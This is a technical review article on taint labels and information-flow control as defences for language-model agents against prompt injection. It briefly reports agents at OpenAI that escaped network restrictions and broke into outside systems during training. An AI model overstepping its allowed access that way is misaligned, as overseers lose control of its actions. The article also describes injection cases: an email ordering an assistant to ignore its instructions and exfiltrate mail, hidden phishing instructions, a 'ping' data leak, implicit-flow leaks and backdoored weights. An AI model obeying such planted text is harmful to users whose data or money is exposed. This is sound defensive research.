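# Taint labels for language-model agents: marking each output by its least trusted input

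## Labels, sources and checks: how taint tracking works

Taint tracking is a computer security technique. A system marks data from untrusted sources, carries the mark along as programs copy and combine the data, and keeps marked data away from places where it could do harm. The mark, called a *taint*, shows that an untrusted source may have influenced the data. Taint tracking belongs to a wider field, *information-flow control*, which also includes preventing leaks of secret data. Researchers and companies now apply both to language-model agents, programs in which a large language model chooses actions, such as sending an email or paying a bill, and other software carries them out.

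### The agent loop and prompt injection

An agent runs in a loop. The program sends the model a conversation history and a list of tools, which are functions for tasks such as reading mail, searching the web or booking a hotel. The model then writes either a reply to the user or a request to call a tool with specific arguments. If it writes a request, the program runs the tool, appends the result to the history and sends the history back to the model. The loop ends when the model writes a final reply. The *planner* is the part of the agent that chooses which tools to call, together with the model it queries. Its *context* is everything it has read so far.

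As *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes this loop, the program runs every tool. The model only produces text that the program can parse as a request, and the program can refuse that request. The history keeps the developer's instructions, the user's request and the tool results in separate messages, but the program joins them into a single string before the model reads them.

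The single string is a security risk because language models work directly on text and, as Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues point out in *AgentDojo* (2024), have no formal way to tell instructions from data. Anyone who can get text into the model's input can therefore try to give it instructions. Security researchers call this *prompt injection*, or *indirect* prompt injection when the instructions arrive in material a tool fetches, such as a web page or a document.

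The running example comes from Costa and colleagues. A user asks an assistant to summarise recent emails about a project and send the summary to the user's manager. Most of the emails are from the user's colleagues, but in one, a stranger tells the assistant to ignore its instructions and send the top email in the mailbox to an outside address. Taking tools away from the assistant doesn't help, because the user's task and the attack both require the same two tools, one to read mail and one to send it.

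Attackers already send emails of this kind. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a campaign that the security firm Barracuda analysed in October 2026. Each message contained an ordinary lure for the human reader, a password-protected attachment, and hidden instructions for the AI assistant that summarises the inbox. These instructions could make the assistant present the message as legitimate or urgent. Barracuda did not disclose how widespread the campaign was. The firm also described an invoice email with hidden instructions for the assistant to add a fake priority action changing a vendor's payment details.

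*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts to attack 13 frontier models this way. About 3% of the attempts (8,648) succeeded. Every model was vulnerable, with success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models have since replaced these and may well do better. But an attacker can easily try again, and even at a 0.5% success rate, a thousand attempts would yield about five successes.

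Researchers often use AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti and colleagues built, for controlled comparisons. It simulates an office workspace, a Slack chat, a travel agency and a bank. The version that Costa and colleagues used has 97 user tasks and 36 injection tasks. Each injection task is an attacker's goal, such as emailing out a security code. After every run, ordinary code inspects the state of the environment to determine whether the user's task and the attacker's task each succeeded.

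Developers can train models to resist injections and run filters to detect them, which lowers the odds of a successful attack but not to zero. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by security researchers from Google, Nvidia, several universities and other organisations, conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past defences inside the model. It concludes that designers should treat the model as an untrusted component and enforce security rules outside it. The conjecture may be wrong, but the conclusion requires only that nobody can currently rule out a successful injection.

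### Labels and their sources

Taint tracking assumes that the injection might work. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* breaks the method into three steps. The system labels each piece of data as the agent takes it in, passes the labels on to whatever the agent derives from that data, and checks them before each tool call.

A *source* is where data came from, such as the user, a file, a mailbox or a website. The system assigns labels based on the source and ignores the content, so an attacker cannot get a better label by writing more persuasively. Data carries an *integrity label*, which records how far the system trusts its sources (in the simplest case, as trusted or untrusted), and a *confidentiality label*, which records who may read the data.

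Trust and confidentiality are separate. In one of Costa and colleagues' examples, a search of a company database returns trusted, confidential data, while a search of the public web returns untrusted, public data. The stranger's email is untrusted and private. The user's request and the developer's instructions normally count as trusted.

Costa and colleagues' design allows a separate label for each field of a tool result, because some fields are easier to trust than others. Mail servers can authenticate a sender's address, and the system generates some of the timestamps itself, but the sender writes the body of the email. For their AgentDojo tests, Costa and colleagues used a coarse rule that marked a field untrusted everywhere if any injection task targeted it. That rule makes every email body in the mailbox untrusted, including those in the manager's emails.

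A less strict rule would trust mail from colleagues. The running example will assume such a rule, though it is risky. By Mascellino's account, the Barracuda sample looked like internal correspondence, with the same mailbox in the "From" and "To" fields, and it came from a public-sector domain. A system that trusted mail for looking internal would have marked it trusted, and no later step would have corrected the label. In deployed systems, settling who decides which label each source gets is a practical problem of its own.

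### Joining labels

When an agent combines several inputs into one output, such as a summary of five emails, the output needs a single label. The *join* operation, written ⊔, returns the least restrictive label that covers all of the inputs.

For integrity there are just two labels, T for trusted and U for untrusted, with the order T ⊑ U. The symbol ⊑ means that data with the label on the left may flow to a place that accepts the label on the right. Trusted data may go wherever untrusted data may go, and the reverse does not hold. The joins are:

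T ⊔ T = T

T ⊔ U = U

U ⊔ U = U

Suppose the assistant reads four emails from colleagues and the one from the stranger. The join is T ⊔ T ⊔ T ⊔ T ⊔ U, which is U, because a single untrusted input makes the join untrusted however many trusted inputs there are. The join of everything the planner has read so far is its *context label*. The usual practice, called *conservative propagation*, is to give that label to whatever the model writes next, because nobody can reliably tell which parts of its context a model used.

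For confidentiality the label can be the set of people who may read the data, and the join is then the intersection of the sets. If A, B and C may read one document, and B, C and D may read another, a text that draws on both gets the label

{A, B, C} ⊔ {B, C, D} = {B, C}

The reason is that A is not allowed to read the second document, and the combined text might contain some of it. Likewise, D is not allowed to read the first. Only B and C are allowed to read both. A label that allows fewer readers is more restrictive.

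Microsoft illustrates reader sets with an example that involves no attacker. Alex asks an agent to deal with unanswered mail. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales figures, and Marco, who is not authorised to see them yet, has written to ask about them. Once the agent has read both emails, its draft reply is labelled {Alex, Priya} ⊔ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so the agent may not send it to Marco on its own authority. If Priya had copied Marco in, the label would have been {Alex, Marco} and the agent could have sent the reply.

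Both sets of labels are *lattices*. A lattice is an ordered set in which any two elements have a least upper bound, called the join, and a greatest lower bound, which taint tracking doesn't need. Because the join is the least upper bound, it adds only the restrictions already on the inputs. Labeling everything untrusted and readable by nobody would also be safe, but it would make the system useless. The join is the same whatever order the inputs arrive in, so the system can keep one running label for the context and update it with each new message. It can also pair the two kinds of label and join each half separately: (T, {A, B}) ⊔ (U, {B, C}) = (U, {B}).

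### The check before a tool call

Labels have no effect until a *policy check* uses them. A policy check is a rule that ordinary code runs before a tool call to allow or block the call based on its labels. Costa and colleagues give two basic policies. The *consequential-action* policy allows a tool call with real effects only if the call and all of its arguments are trusted. The *confidentiality* policy lets a call send data through a channel only if everyone who can read that channel is also allowed to read the data.

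In the running example, the context label is T when the user's request arrives. The planner issues a call to read the mailbox, which the check allows because reading has no outside effects. The five emails come back, and because one has a body labelled U, the context label becomes U. Suppose the injection succeeds and the model writes a call to send the top email to the attacker. That call is labelled U because the model wrote it in a context labelled U. Sending mail is consequential, so the check blocks the call.

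The system did not need to recognise the attack to block it. It would have treated an email about lunch from the same stranger the same way. Unfortunately, the check also blocks the summary to the manager, because the model would write that request in the same untrusted context. Much of the research on taint labels for agents is an attempt to allow the summary while still blocking the attack.

The confidentiality policy also blocks the theft, but because the attacker is not allowed to read the top email. By itself, this policy doesn't stop the attacker from steering the agent; it only limits what a steered agent can disclose. An injected order to delete the mailbox would pass, because deletion doesn't disclose anything. Reader sets can also block legitimate work. If the readers of an email are its sender and its recipients, as Costa and colleagues assume for AgentDojo, then the stranger's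 email carries {user, stranger}. Joining it with project emails that the user, the manager and a colleague may read leaves {user}. Since this excludes the manager, the confidentiality policy would also block the summary.

In Microsoft's version, a check can allow the call, block it, or send it to a human for review. Human review is useful as long as it is rare, since people who approve requests all day stop reading them.

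Taint tracking depends on code that the attacker cannot reach. An attacker can write anything in an email but cannot change the email's label. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* places the labels, the code that propagates them and the code that enforces them in the *trusted computing base*, the part of a system that has to work correctly for any security claim to hold. The paper also shows how missing a single way for data to leave can undo the other protections. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, required human approval for many shell commands that could send data to unknown domains, but its developers had let the network command "ping" run without approval. An instruction hidden in a code file could make the agent read secret keys and leak them through the domain lookup that "ping" performs.

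### Older uses of the idea

The lattice dates from 1976, when Denning published *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*. Most access controls at the time governed who could open a file and took little account of where its contents went afterwards. Denning showed that security classes with a join make those later flows tractable to check. The paper also separated *explicit flow*, in which a program passes data directly from one place to another, from *implicit flow*, in which the program's choice of action reveals information. For example, if an assistant creates a calendar event only when an email asks for a meeting, anyone who sees the event learns something about the email, even though the assistant copied none of its text. *TaintDroid* (Enck, Gilbert and colleagues, 2010) brought taint tracking to Android phones. It marked data at a source such as the GPS receiver, followed the marks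 through variables, messages and files, and raised a report when marked data reached a *sink*, usually the network. Of the 30 popular apps tested, 15 sent users' locations to advertising servers. TaintDroid could be precise because the phone's interpreter exposed each step by which an app copied a value, though apps could still evade it through implicit flows. A language model doesn't expose its copying in this way.

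### What a taint label leaves open

A taint label records who could have influenced a text, not whether the text is true. A stranger may have a project deadline right when a manager has it wrong, and models make mistakes even when all their input is trusted. An untrusted label also doesn't mean that a text is harmful, since most untrusted email is harmless.

The label also doesn't show which sources a text drew on. The assistant's summary would carry U even if it used nothing from the stranger's email, because the email was in the context when the model wrote it. Estimating which inputs influenced an output is a separate and much less certain task, called *attribution*. "Untrusted" is therefore the weaker of the two integrity labels, since it means only that an outsider might have influenced the text. "Trusted" means that no untrusted text was in the context, and a system can act on that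 if the sources are labeled correctly.

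## Why one untrusted input taints the whole output

Conservative propagation looks wasteful, since it taints even a summary that uses nothing from the stranger's email. The argument for it is short:

1. Any token in the context can affect any token that the model writes later. (Tokens are the words and pieces of words that a model reads and writes.)
2. Nobody can yet read off which tokens did affect it.
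3. An attacker chooses the untrusted text.
4. So the only safe label for an output is the join of the labels of everything the model has read.

These claims rest on quite different kinds of evidence, and the word "only" in the conclusion turns out to need a qualification.

### Whether every token can matter

Nearly all current language models are transformers. At each position in the text, a transformer computes a list of numbers, called a hidden state, from the token at that position and every token before it. It predicts the next token from the hidden state at the last position, so any earlier token can influence the prediction. The network could still discard most of the information in those tokens, and researchers have often assumed that it does.

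In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that if a model starts from random weights and is trained for any finite number of ordinary steps, then with probability one any two different prompts produce different final hidden states.

The proof takes two different prompts and treats the distance between their final hidden states as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, so it is zero either everywhere or only on a vanishingly thin set of weights. A single choice of weights that separates the two prompts rules out the first case. Nikolaou and colleagues construct one, for example by making the last position attend almost entirely to the first token at which the prompts differ. Random starting weights miss the thin set with probability one, and training steps don't move them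 onto it. In billions of comparisons on six models, no two prompts had the same final state. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) extends the proof from hidden states to a model's next-token probabilities.

The theorem has exceptions. It concerns exact real numbers, while computers round, and a designer can force two prompts to collide, for instance by giving two tokens the same internal representation. The bigger limitation here is that the theorem doesn't show that every token affects what the model writes, because the differences it establishes may be as small as the tenth decimal place. Changing a comma in the stranger's email will almost surely change the probabilities for the next word, but the model will nearly always write the same word.

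The theorem rules out the argument that the network discards so much of its context that someone could prove a given email irrelevant. It doesn't show that a stranger can change what the assistant does. The evidence for that comes from successful attacks, including the 0.5% of attempts that worked against the most resistant model in the public competition.

Hidden states don't depend on later tokens, so untrusted text can't taint anything the model wrote before that text arrived. The assistant's request to read the mailbox therefore keeps the label T, even though the mailbox contains an attack.

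### Whether anyone can tell which tokens did

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists propagating labels through language models as an open research problem. Inside a model, every input contributes to the same lists of numbers, so there are no separate copies of the data to follow.

A system could instead look for resemblances between the output and the inputs. This may work for a summary, where a sentence about a deadline resembles the email it came from, but tool calls are harder. An email can cause the assistant to delete a calendar event without sharing any words with the deletion request. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) tested NeuroTaint, a detector that estimates influence from outside the model, on 400 scenarios. NeuroTaint missed 13 real flows and raised 16 false alarms. In some misses, untrusted text had changed a tool call but left hardly any trace in the call's arguments.

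That score is respectable for a measuring instrument but less reassuring for a security check, where a single missed flow may result in an unauthorized payment.

Assuming that every input flows into every output, instead of measuring which ones do, can taint outputs unnecessarily. *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* (2026) studied ordinary programs that insert text into a prompt and then use the model's answer. Three reviewers judged whether content from each inserted text reached each dangerous operation. Assuming that it always did caught every real flow, but only 31.2% of the predicted flows were real, so by that measure roughly two in three taints were unnecessary. Some of those taints might become necessary if an attacker wrote the inserted text, since the reviewers were judging programs in normal use.

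### Why the attacker's choice matters

A detector's error rate is an average over a set of test texts, and the attacker's email doesn't come from that set. The attacker can write many versions and keep whichever one influences the model without setting off the detector. A second line of defence doesn't necessarily help. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* cites research in which attacks optimised separately against a model and against its guard got past the two together.

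Most strangers aren't attackers, and real attackers usually can't see the rest of the context or rehearse against the exact system. Both facts lower the odds of a successful attack. Model training and injection filters can already make success unlikely, so the reason to add labels is to protect the system even when an attack fools the model.

If any input token may have affected the output, nobody can tell which ones did, and the attacker chooses the tokens, then the output's label must keep every input's restrictions to be safe. The join of the inputs' labels is the least restrictive label that does this.

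This holds only for text the model has read. If a system keeps the stranger's email out of the model's context, it can justify the label T for what the model writes, and most proposals for improving on the basic rule do some version of this. Having a different model read the email does not by itself make the output trusted. In *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026), a quarantined model, one without tools, reads untrusted text, and its summary of an untrusted email stays untrusted. Otherwise an attacker could get untrusted text labeled as trusted by having a model rephrase it. *Agent libOS* (2026), a system for running agents, also joins labels conservatively and does not try to infer that an output is independent of some input.

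### The rule as an algorithm

Costa and colleagues express the rule in ordinary code, as two algorithms. Algorithm 5, the *basic planner* with taint tracking, keeps the records and selects the next step. Algorithm 4, the *planning loop*, carries out those steps by querying the model, checking the policy and running tools.

The basic planner stores the conversation history and one label for all of it, the context label. When a message with label ℓ arrives, the planner appends the message to the history and updates the label:

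context label := context label ⊔ ℓ

After a user message or a tool result, the planner has the loop query the model with the whole history. After the model requests a tool call, the planner has the loop make the call, and it gives the call and each of its arguments the label of the request. After a final answer, the planner finishes.

The planning loop labels whatever comes back. A response from the model gets the join of the history's label and the label of the tool descriptions, which the design assumes to be trusted. Before a tool call, the loop runs the policy check and stops if the check fails. Otherwise it runs the tool and labels the result with

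(labels of all the data the tool may read) ⊔ (label of the call) ⊔ (labels of the arguments)

Any data the tool may write gets the same label as the context. If the policy lets the assistant create a calendar event in an untrusted context, the event becomes untrusted, and any agent that reads it later inherits the taint.

The running example has four emails from trusted colleagues and one from the stranger. The policy requires consequential calls and their arguments to be trusted.

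| Step | What happens | Label of the new message | Context label afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user asks for a summary to go to the manager | T | T |
| 2 | The model requests a read of the mailbox | T ⊔ T = T | T |
| 3 | The check passes, and the tool returns five emails | T ⊔ T ⊔ T ⊔ T ⊔ U = U | U |
| 4 | The model obeys the stranger and requests that the top email go to the outside address | U ⊔ T = U | U |
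| 5 | The check finds U where the policy requires T, and the loop blocks the call | none | U |

Suppose the model had ignored the stranger and tried to send the summary to the manager. The basic planner would still label the recipient untrusted, even though the user named the manager as the recipient in a trusted message. The model wrote the address at step 4, after reading the stranger's email, and the planner gives every argument the label of the whole request. It cannot rule out that the stranger chose the address.

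Neither algorithm lowers the context label. If the user types a new request after step 5, the request has the label T, but the context label stays U because U ⊔ T = U. The agent therefore cannot complete many legitimate tasks.

As written, Algorithm 4 aborts when a check fails. In Costa and colleagues' experiments, the loop instead reported the violation to the model as the tool's result, so that the model could look for another way to do the task.

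### What the check guarantees

Under this policy, every consequential call that runs comes from a model that had read only trusted text. This is because a join equals T only if every label in it is T, so a call can carry T only if every message before it did. The guarantee is appealing because it doesn't depend on the model's judgment.

The experiments agree. With GPT-4o and no policy checks, the basic planner fell to 152 injections in AgentDojo. With the checks on, it fell to none. (AgentDojo's automatic scoring still counted a few successes. Costa and colleagues inspected these by hand and rejected them. Some were calls that the policy had in fact stopped, and others were actions the policy permits, such as creating a calendar event with no participants.)

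The zero should be interpreted cautiously because Costa and colleagues based their labels on the benchmark's own attacks, so every attack already had the right label. The experiment shows that the code behaves as predicted when the labels are right, but not how often they would be right in a real deployment.

The guarantee also covers only the calls that run. An outsider can still prevent a call, even without an injection. One ordinary email from a stranger is enough to keep the summary from reaching the manager.

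### Noninterference and explicit secrecy

For secrets, the guarantee is harder to state, because information can escape without anybody copying it.

The strict standard is *noninterference*, which computer scientists defined in 1982. It requires that secrets have no effect on what an outsider sees. Let d₁ and d₂ be two possible states of all the data that the tools can reach, and write d₁ =ᴸ d₂ if they agree on everything public (L stands for low confidentiality). An agent satisfies noninterference if, whenever d₁ =ᴸ d₂, running it from d₁ and from d₂ produces states that also agree on everything public.

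Costa and colleagues aim for a weaker property called *explicit secrecy*. Take one particular run, and let g be the combined effect of its tool calls on the data. Explicit secrecy requires that

if d₁ =ᴸ d₂, then g(d₁) =ᴸ g(d₂)

The difference is that g stays fixed. Explicit secrecy requires that this sequence of steps not move secret data into public places. It still allows the secret to affect which steps the agent takes, so it rules out explicit flows but not implicit ones.

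A small example shows how the two differ. A confidential file records whether a merger will go ahead. The agent reads the file, then calls a weather tool if the merger will go ahead and a currency tool if it won't. Neither tool takes arguments, and each only opens a fixed public web page. An outsider can see each page's visit count, and both counts start at 0.

The counts, with weather first, end at (1, 0) if the merger is on and (0, 1) if it is off. Explicit secrecy holds for the run that called the weather tool, because g there means "add one to the weather count", which gives (1, 0) from either starting state. It holds for the currency run in the same way. Noninterference fails because the two starting states look identical to an outsider and the two final states don't, so the outsider can tell from the counts whether the merger is on.

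The confidentiality policy doesn't stop this. It checks the data that a call sends out in its arguments, and these calls have no arguments.

An attacker who can steer the agent can extract more than one bit. A six-digit security code has a million possible values, or about 20 bits, so 20 visits, each to one page or the other, can reveal the whole code. The policy on consequential actions would block these visits because the attacker's text has tainted the context, but only if the designers classed opening a web page as consequential.

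Costa and colleagues accept this gap because, they argue, enforcing noninterference would essentially mean that once any tool may have read a secret, the agent can't call any tool that may write something public. After opening the merger file, the assistant couldn't look up the weather for an unrelated trip. They note that TaintDroid and web browsers make the same compromise. It seems reasonable for accidental leaks, which are slow and hard to exploit. It is less reassuring for deliberate leaks, since a hostile phone app could also evade TaintDroid through implicit flows, and a language model takes new instructions from whatever it reads.

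### Tracking control flow as well

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, reject the compromise. They define the LLMbda calculus, a small, mathematically defined programming language for agents. Its programs can send messages to a model, receive replies, copy or clear a conversation, and run code that the model writes. Every value and every conversation carries a label.

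The language also has a *program-counter label*, which records the labels of the data that decided which code is now running. When a program branches on a secret, the program-counter label becomes secret until the branch ends, and everything the program computes in the branch is at least that secret. In the merger example, both page visits would happen under a secret program-counter label, so a check on the two tools could block the visits. The label also covers the model's own decisions, because when a program runs a model's reply as code, the program-counter label is the label of the conversation that produced the reply.

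Raising labels inside a branch isn't quite enough, because a secret can also escape through the branch that a program *doesn't* take. Garby and colleagues found this leak in CaMeL, a system in which a model turns the user's request into a program and a label-tracking interpreter runs it. Their example adapts a puzzle from the 1970s, and goes roughly like this:

```
rich = True
tmp = True
if balance > threshold: tmp = False
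if tmp: rich = False
if rich: send_email(...)
```

The balance is secret, and CaMeL raises a variable's label only on the branch that runs. If the balance is high, the third line sets `tmp` to False and marks it secret. The fourth line then does nothing, so `rich` stays True and public. The fifth line checks only `rich`, which is public, so the email goes out. If the balance is low, `rich` becomes False and no email goes out. Whether the email goes out therefore reveals whether the balance is high or low, but none of the labels show this leak.

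LLMbda blocks the equivalent trick with conversations. In one of Garby and colleagues' test programs, the agent tells the model that x is false, then sends "Set x = true" only if a secret is true, and finally asks for x. The interpreter stops the run at the conditional message, because the message would change a public conversation based on a secret. Marking the conversation secret instead wouldn't prevent the leak, because that would happen only when the secret is true. When the secret is false, the model would answer "false" in a conversation that was still public.

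Girrens and Wang also use a program-counter label, but they check the program before it runs. SPA's planner writes a complete plan before calling any tool, and a checker goes through both branches of every condition under the raised label, so the check doesn't depend on which branch the agent will take.

For LLMbda, Garby and colleagues prove a form of noninterference that allows for chance, since language models choose their words partly at random. (Costa and colleagues' formal treatment assumes a model that always gives the same reply to the same input.) Take two starting situations that differ only in secrets. Let μ(q) be the probability that the first finishes with the public result q, and ν(q) the same for the second. Ideally μ and ν would be identical. The theorem falls slightly short of that, because some runs never finish, including those that a check stops, and so the probabilities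 may add up to less than 1. What it establishes is that there is a third list of probabilities ω, also adding up to at most 1, such that for every q

μ(q) ≤ ω(q) and ν(q) ≤ ω(q)

If both situations always lead to a finished run, μ and ν each add up to 1, so ω cannot exceed either, and μ = ν. If runs fail to finish 10% of the time in one situation and 20% in the other, the statistical distance between μ and ν (half the sum of their absolute differences) is at most the average of the two failure rates, 0.15.

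Garby and colleagues construct ω by defining a second way to run the program, which skips each computation as soon as its label becomes one the outsider can't see. This version never uses the secrets, so it gives the same probabilities in both situations. It also finishes at least as often as the real program. The same theorem works for integrity, with untrusted data in place of secret data. Untrusted input can affect whether the run finishes, but otherwise results with a trusted label don't depend on it. They checked the proofs in the proof assistant Lean, and the interpreter they verified is the one that calls the model.

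So the theorem still allows a secret to influence whether a run finishes. A single run leaks little this way, but a great deal can leak if an outside program keeps restarting blocked runs, because an attacker can then collect one bit per attempt. Garby and colleagues point out that CaMeL makes this possible by retrying failed programs from ordinary code outside its label-tracking interpreter.

One drawback of the stronger theorem is that it makes correcting code awkward. Agents that write code normally send error messages back to the model and ask for a corrected version, but under LLMbda's rules an error message from an untrusted tool would taint the conversation and every later plan. Garby and colleagues' agent, Randori, therefore tests its program on made-up data until it works, and only then runs it on real data.

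Some tasks also need the program to relabel untrusted data as trusted, a deliberate step called endorsement. On 16 AgentDojo banking tasks, each run three times with Qwen3.7-plus, Randori completed 36 of 48 runs with endorsement and 30 without. Across all three models tested, 2 of 1,296 attacks succeeded when endorsement was available. Both were on a task in which the user tells the agent to make the payment specified in a file, and the attacker had rewritten that file.

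None of this shows how much the program-counter label alone reduces performance, and neither does SPA. Switching on flow control cut SPA's score on AgentDojo from 53.0% to 29.0%, but Girrens and Wang attribute the drop mainly to the ordinary rule against feeding untrusted data into trusted actions. Another limitation is that LLMbda's theorem treats tools and data sources as part of the program, whereas a real mail server is outside it.

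### Where the guarantee fails

All of these proofs rely on labels that somebody else assigned. If a system wrongly marks the stranger's email T, both algorithms run as designed and the attack succeeds. Labels that are too strict are a safer error. For example, Costa and colleagues infer who may read an email from its sender and recipients, so the label is stricter than necessary if the sender has shared the email more widely. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests that signed documentation could justify a better label in some cases, but proving who wrote a text does not show that the text is safe to obey.

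Tool descriptions are easy to mislabel. Costa and colleagues assume the descriptions are trusted, and the basic planner sends them to the model with every query. Girrens and Wang consider an attacker who supplies one of the tools and hides instructions in its name or description. The model would read those instructions before any tool had run, in a context still labelled T. Labelling the descriptions U would be more accurate, but then the basic planner could never take a consequential action.

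The model's weights raise the same difficulty. Algorithm 4 computes a reply's label only from the history and the tool descriptions, so in effect it treats the model as fully trusted. Somebody who tampered with the model's training could plant behaviour that appears even when every message is trusted, and the training data needn't look suspicious. In the experiments behind *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, a model told to love a certain animal writes lists of numbers, and a second model trained on those lists can pick up the preference.

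*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues for treating the model as untrusted, including the possibility that it contains hidden backdoors. Integrity labels can't usefully express this, because counting the model as an untrusted source would make every output U. Reader sets work better here, because a check that allows only the manager to receive a document works the same way whether or not the model can be trusted.

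A model can also go wrong when nobody is attacking it. In one of Costa and colleagues' tests, the user asked the agent to change a bank password if it found a suspicious transaction. Using trusted fields such as amounts and dates, the agent decided that a large payment was suspicious and changed the password without reading the payment's description. The call was correctly labeled T, so the check allowed it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a far more serious case at OpenAI. During internal training and evaluation, with some safeguards switched off, agents got around their network restrictions, broke into systems at the AI company Hugging Face and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster. No outside attacker was directing them, so a label that records outside influence would not address the problem.

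Finally, an attack can succeed without changing any tool calls. Suppose the user only wants to read the summary on screen. The stranger's email could tell the model to leave out a colleague's warning, or to report that the deadline has moved. Costa and colleagues treat replies to the user as inconsequential, so no check applies. One of AgentDojo's attacks gets a travel assistant to praise a particular destination in this way, and Costa and colleagues say their design doesn't protect against it. The phishing emails that Barracuda analysed were similarly meant to make the assistant vouch for them to the person reading the summary. That person can then make the payment by hand, and no software will check the labels. The summary does carry the label U, so an interface could display the label or a stricter policy could withhold the text. But withholding everything written by outsiders would leave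 the assistant with little use for reading mail.

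## Over-tainting: when every output carries the same label

Suppose the user in the running example gives up on the summary and asks the assistant to pay an electricity bill, typing the amount and account number into the request. The basic planner blocks the payment. Nothing in it came from the stranger, but the stranger's email is still in the context, so the context label is still U.

*Over-tainting* occurs when a label is more restrictive than the real influences on the output warrant. Its build-up over a long run is also called *label creep*, a term from older research on programming languages. *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models* (Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues, 2024) applied the term to language models. In the paper's example, an agent retrieves several documents, including a search result from an untrusted website. The agent could have given the same answer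 from the trusted documents alone, but conservative propagation still labels the answer untrusted, so a second tool that requires trusted input can't use it.

### Why the label never recovers

A join is at least as restrictive as each of its inputs, so the context label can only stay the same or become more restrictive.

Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, a permission system for agents, prove two propositions about such labels. (They order labels the other way round, so their "meet" is the join here.) The *collapse* proposition says that if an agent starts with the label ℓ₀ and takes in n inputs one at a time, its final label is

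ℓ₀ ⊔ ℓ₁ ⊔ ℓ₂ ⊔ … ⊔ ℓₙ

The proof is a short induction. Each step intersects the sets of permitted readers and keeps the lower of two trust levels, and both operations give the same result however the steps are grouped.

A single running label therefore discards a lot of information. One untrusted email has the same effect on the label as a hundred, and an email from an hour ago counts as much as one from the last step.

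The other proposition says that the label eventually settles. Every real change removes at least one reader or lowers the trust level by at least one step, so with |U| people and |T| trust levels there can be at most

|U| + |T| − 1

changes. With four people and two trust levels, that is five. The agent can then go on reading forever without its label getting any worse, though by then the label may be "untrusted, readable by nobody".

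Kravchenko and colleagues also prove that once a call has failed a check for lack of trust or permitted readers, further reading can't make it pass. They describe a support agent that reads a public issue tracker and then can't write to its own company's database. APPA offers several workarounds, such as reading the tracker in a disposable side conversation, but each needs a mechanism beyond the join.

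### How quickly the label becomes uninformative

Suppose each source that an agent reads is untrusted with probability 0.1, independently of the others. The context label is T only if every source is trusted, which after n sources has probability

q = 0.9ⁿ

The information in the label, measured in bits, is

−q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

Someone learns one bit from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If the answer is nearly always "yes", they learn almost nothing from another "yes".

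| Sources read | Chance that the context label is T | Information in the label (bits) | Chance that an output labelled U drew on an untrusted source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.47 | 100% |
| 7 | 0.48 | 1.00 | 19% |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.93 | 15% |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.53 | 11% |
| 50 | 0.005 | 0.05 | 10% |

The last column assumes that each output draws on just one of the sources, picked at random. Without the label, the chance that this source is untrusted is 10%. After 50 sources, the label U raises that chance to only 10.05%. The label T would still be very informative, but only about one context in 200 would have it.

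Real sources aren't independent. An agent working through internal documents may read no untrusted text all day, while an agent browsing the web reads little else. This clustering leaves more clean contexts than the formula predicts for the same average share of untrusted sources. The result also depends heavily on the 0.1 probability that a source is untrusted. If only 1% of sources are untrusted, an agent has to read 69 sources before its context is more likely to be tainted than clean. On the other hand, agents often read in bulk, and under the labels that Costa and colleagues used for AgentDojo, reading the mailbox once is enough to taint the context.

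### An uninformative label can be correct

If an agent reads public web pages and writes reports about them, every report correctly carries the label U. Nobody learns anything from the label, but it doesn't block anything if the agent only shows its reports to the user.

One complaint about labels that always come out the same is that people learn little from them. The other is that they stop useful work, which even a correct and informative label can do. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that agents may legitimately need to follow external documentation. For example, a coding agent that reads a library's installation page has to run the commands on that page. Those commands come from an outsider, so U is the right label, and a strict policy will stop the agent at the first command.

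Labelling an output by its least trusted input assumes that every input affects the output. For single calls to a model, that assumption is usually right. In *Sightline*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) examined programs from 2,103 families of open-source repositories (a family is a repository together with its copies). These programs insert pieces of text into a prompt and then use the model's answer. Between 12% and 14% of the inserted pieces had no visible effect on the answer, because the model ignored them, lacked the context to use them, or refused the request.

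This doesn't necessarily conflict with the earlier finding, from the study of ordinary programs, that only 31.2% of predicted flows were real. That study tested whether text reached a dangerous operation, while Xu and colleagues tested only whether it reached the model's answer, which can happen without the text reaching a dangerous operation.

Over-tainting is probably worse in long agent runs than in single calls, since by the fiftieth step most of the context comes from earlier steps. *Ghost in the Agent* also tested FIDES, the full system that Costa and colleagues built on top of taint labels, on its 400 scenarios. FIDES raised 106 false alarms, mostly because it treated the existence of a path from an untrusted source to a sensitive tool as strong evidence that content had travelled along it. Many of the scenarios were decoys designed to provoke that mistake, so the count is a poor guide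 to everyday error rates. FIDES also missed 92 real flows, some of them across sessions, so coarse labels don't guarantee that a system catches everything.

The remedy depends on whether the label is correct. Better attribution could fix a wrong label, but it doesn't help when a correct label blocks the installation. In that case, someone has to keep the untrusted text away from the planner or decide to trust it.

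### What the basic planner loses on AgentDojo

To measure how much work the policy checks block, Costa and colleagues ran the basic planner on AgentDojo's ordinary user tasks, with no attacks, first without the checks and then with them. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed, averaged over five runs, for GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1.

| Suite | GPT-4o, checks off | GPT-4o, checks on | o1, checks off | o1, checks on |
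|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0 | 37.0 | 70.0 | 48.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 96.2 | 37.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 87.6 | 17.1 |
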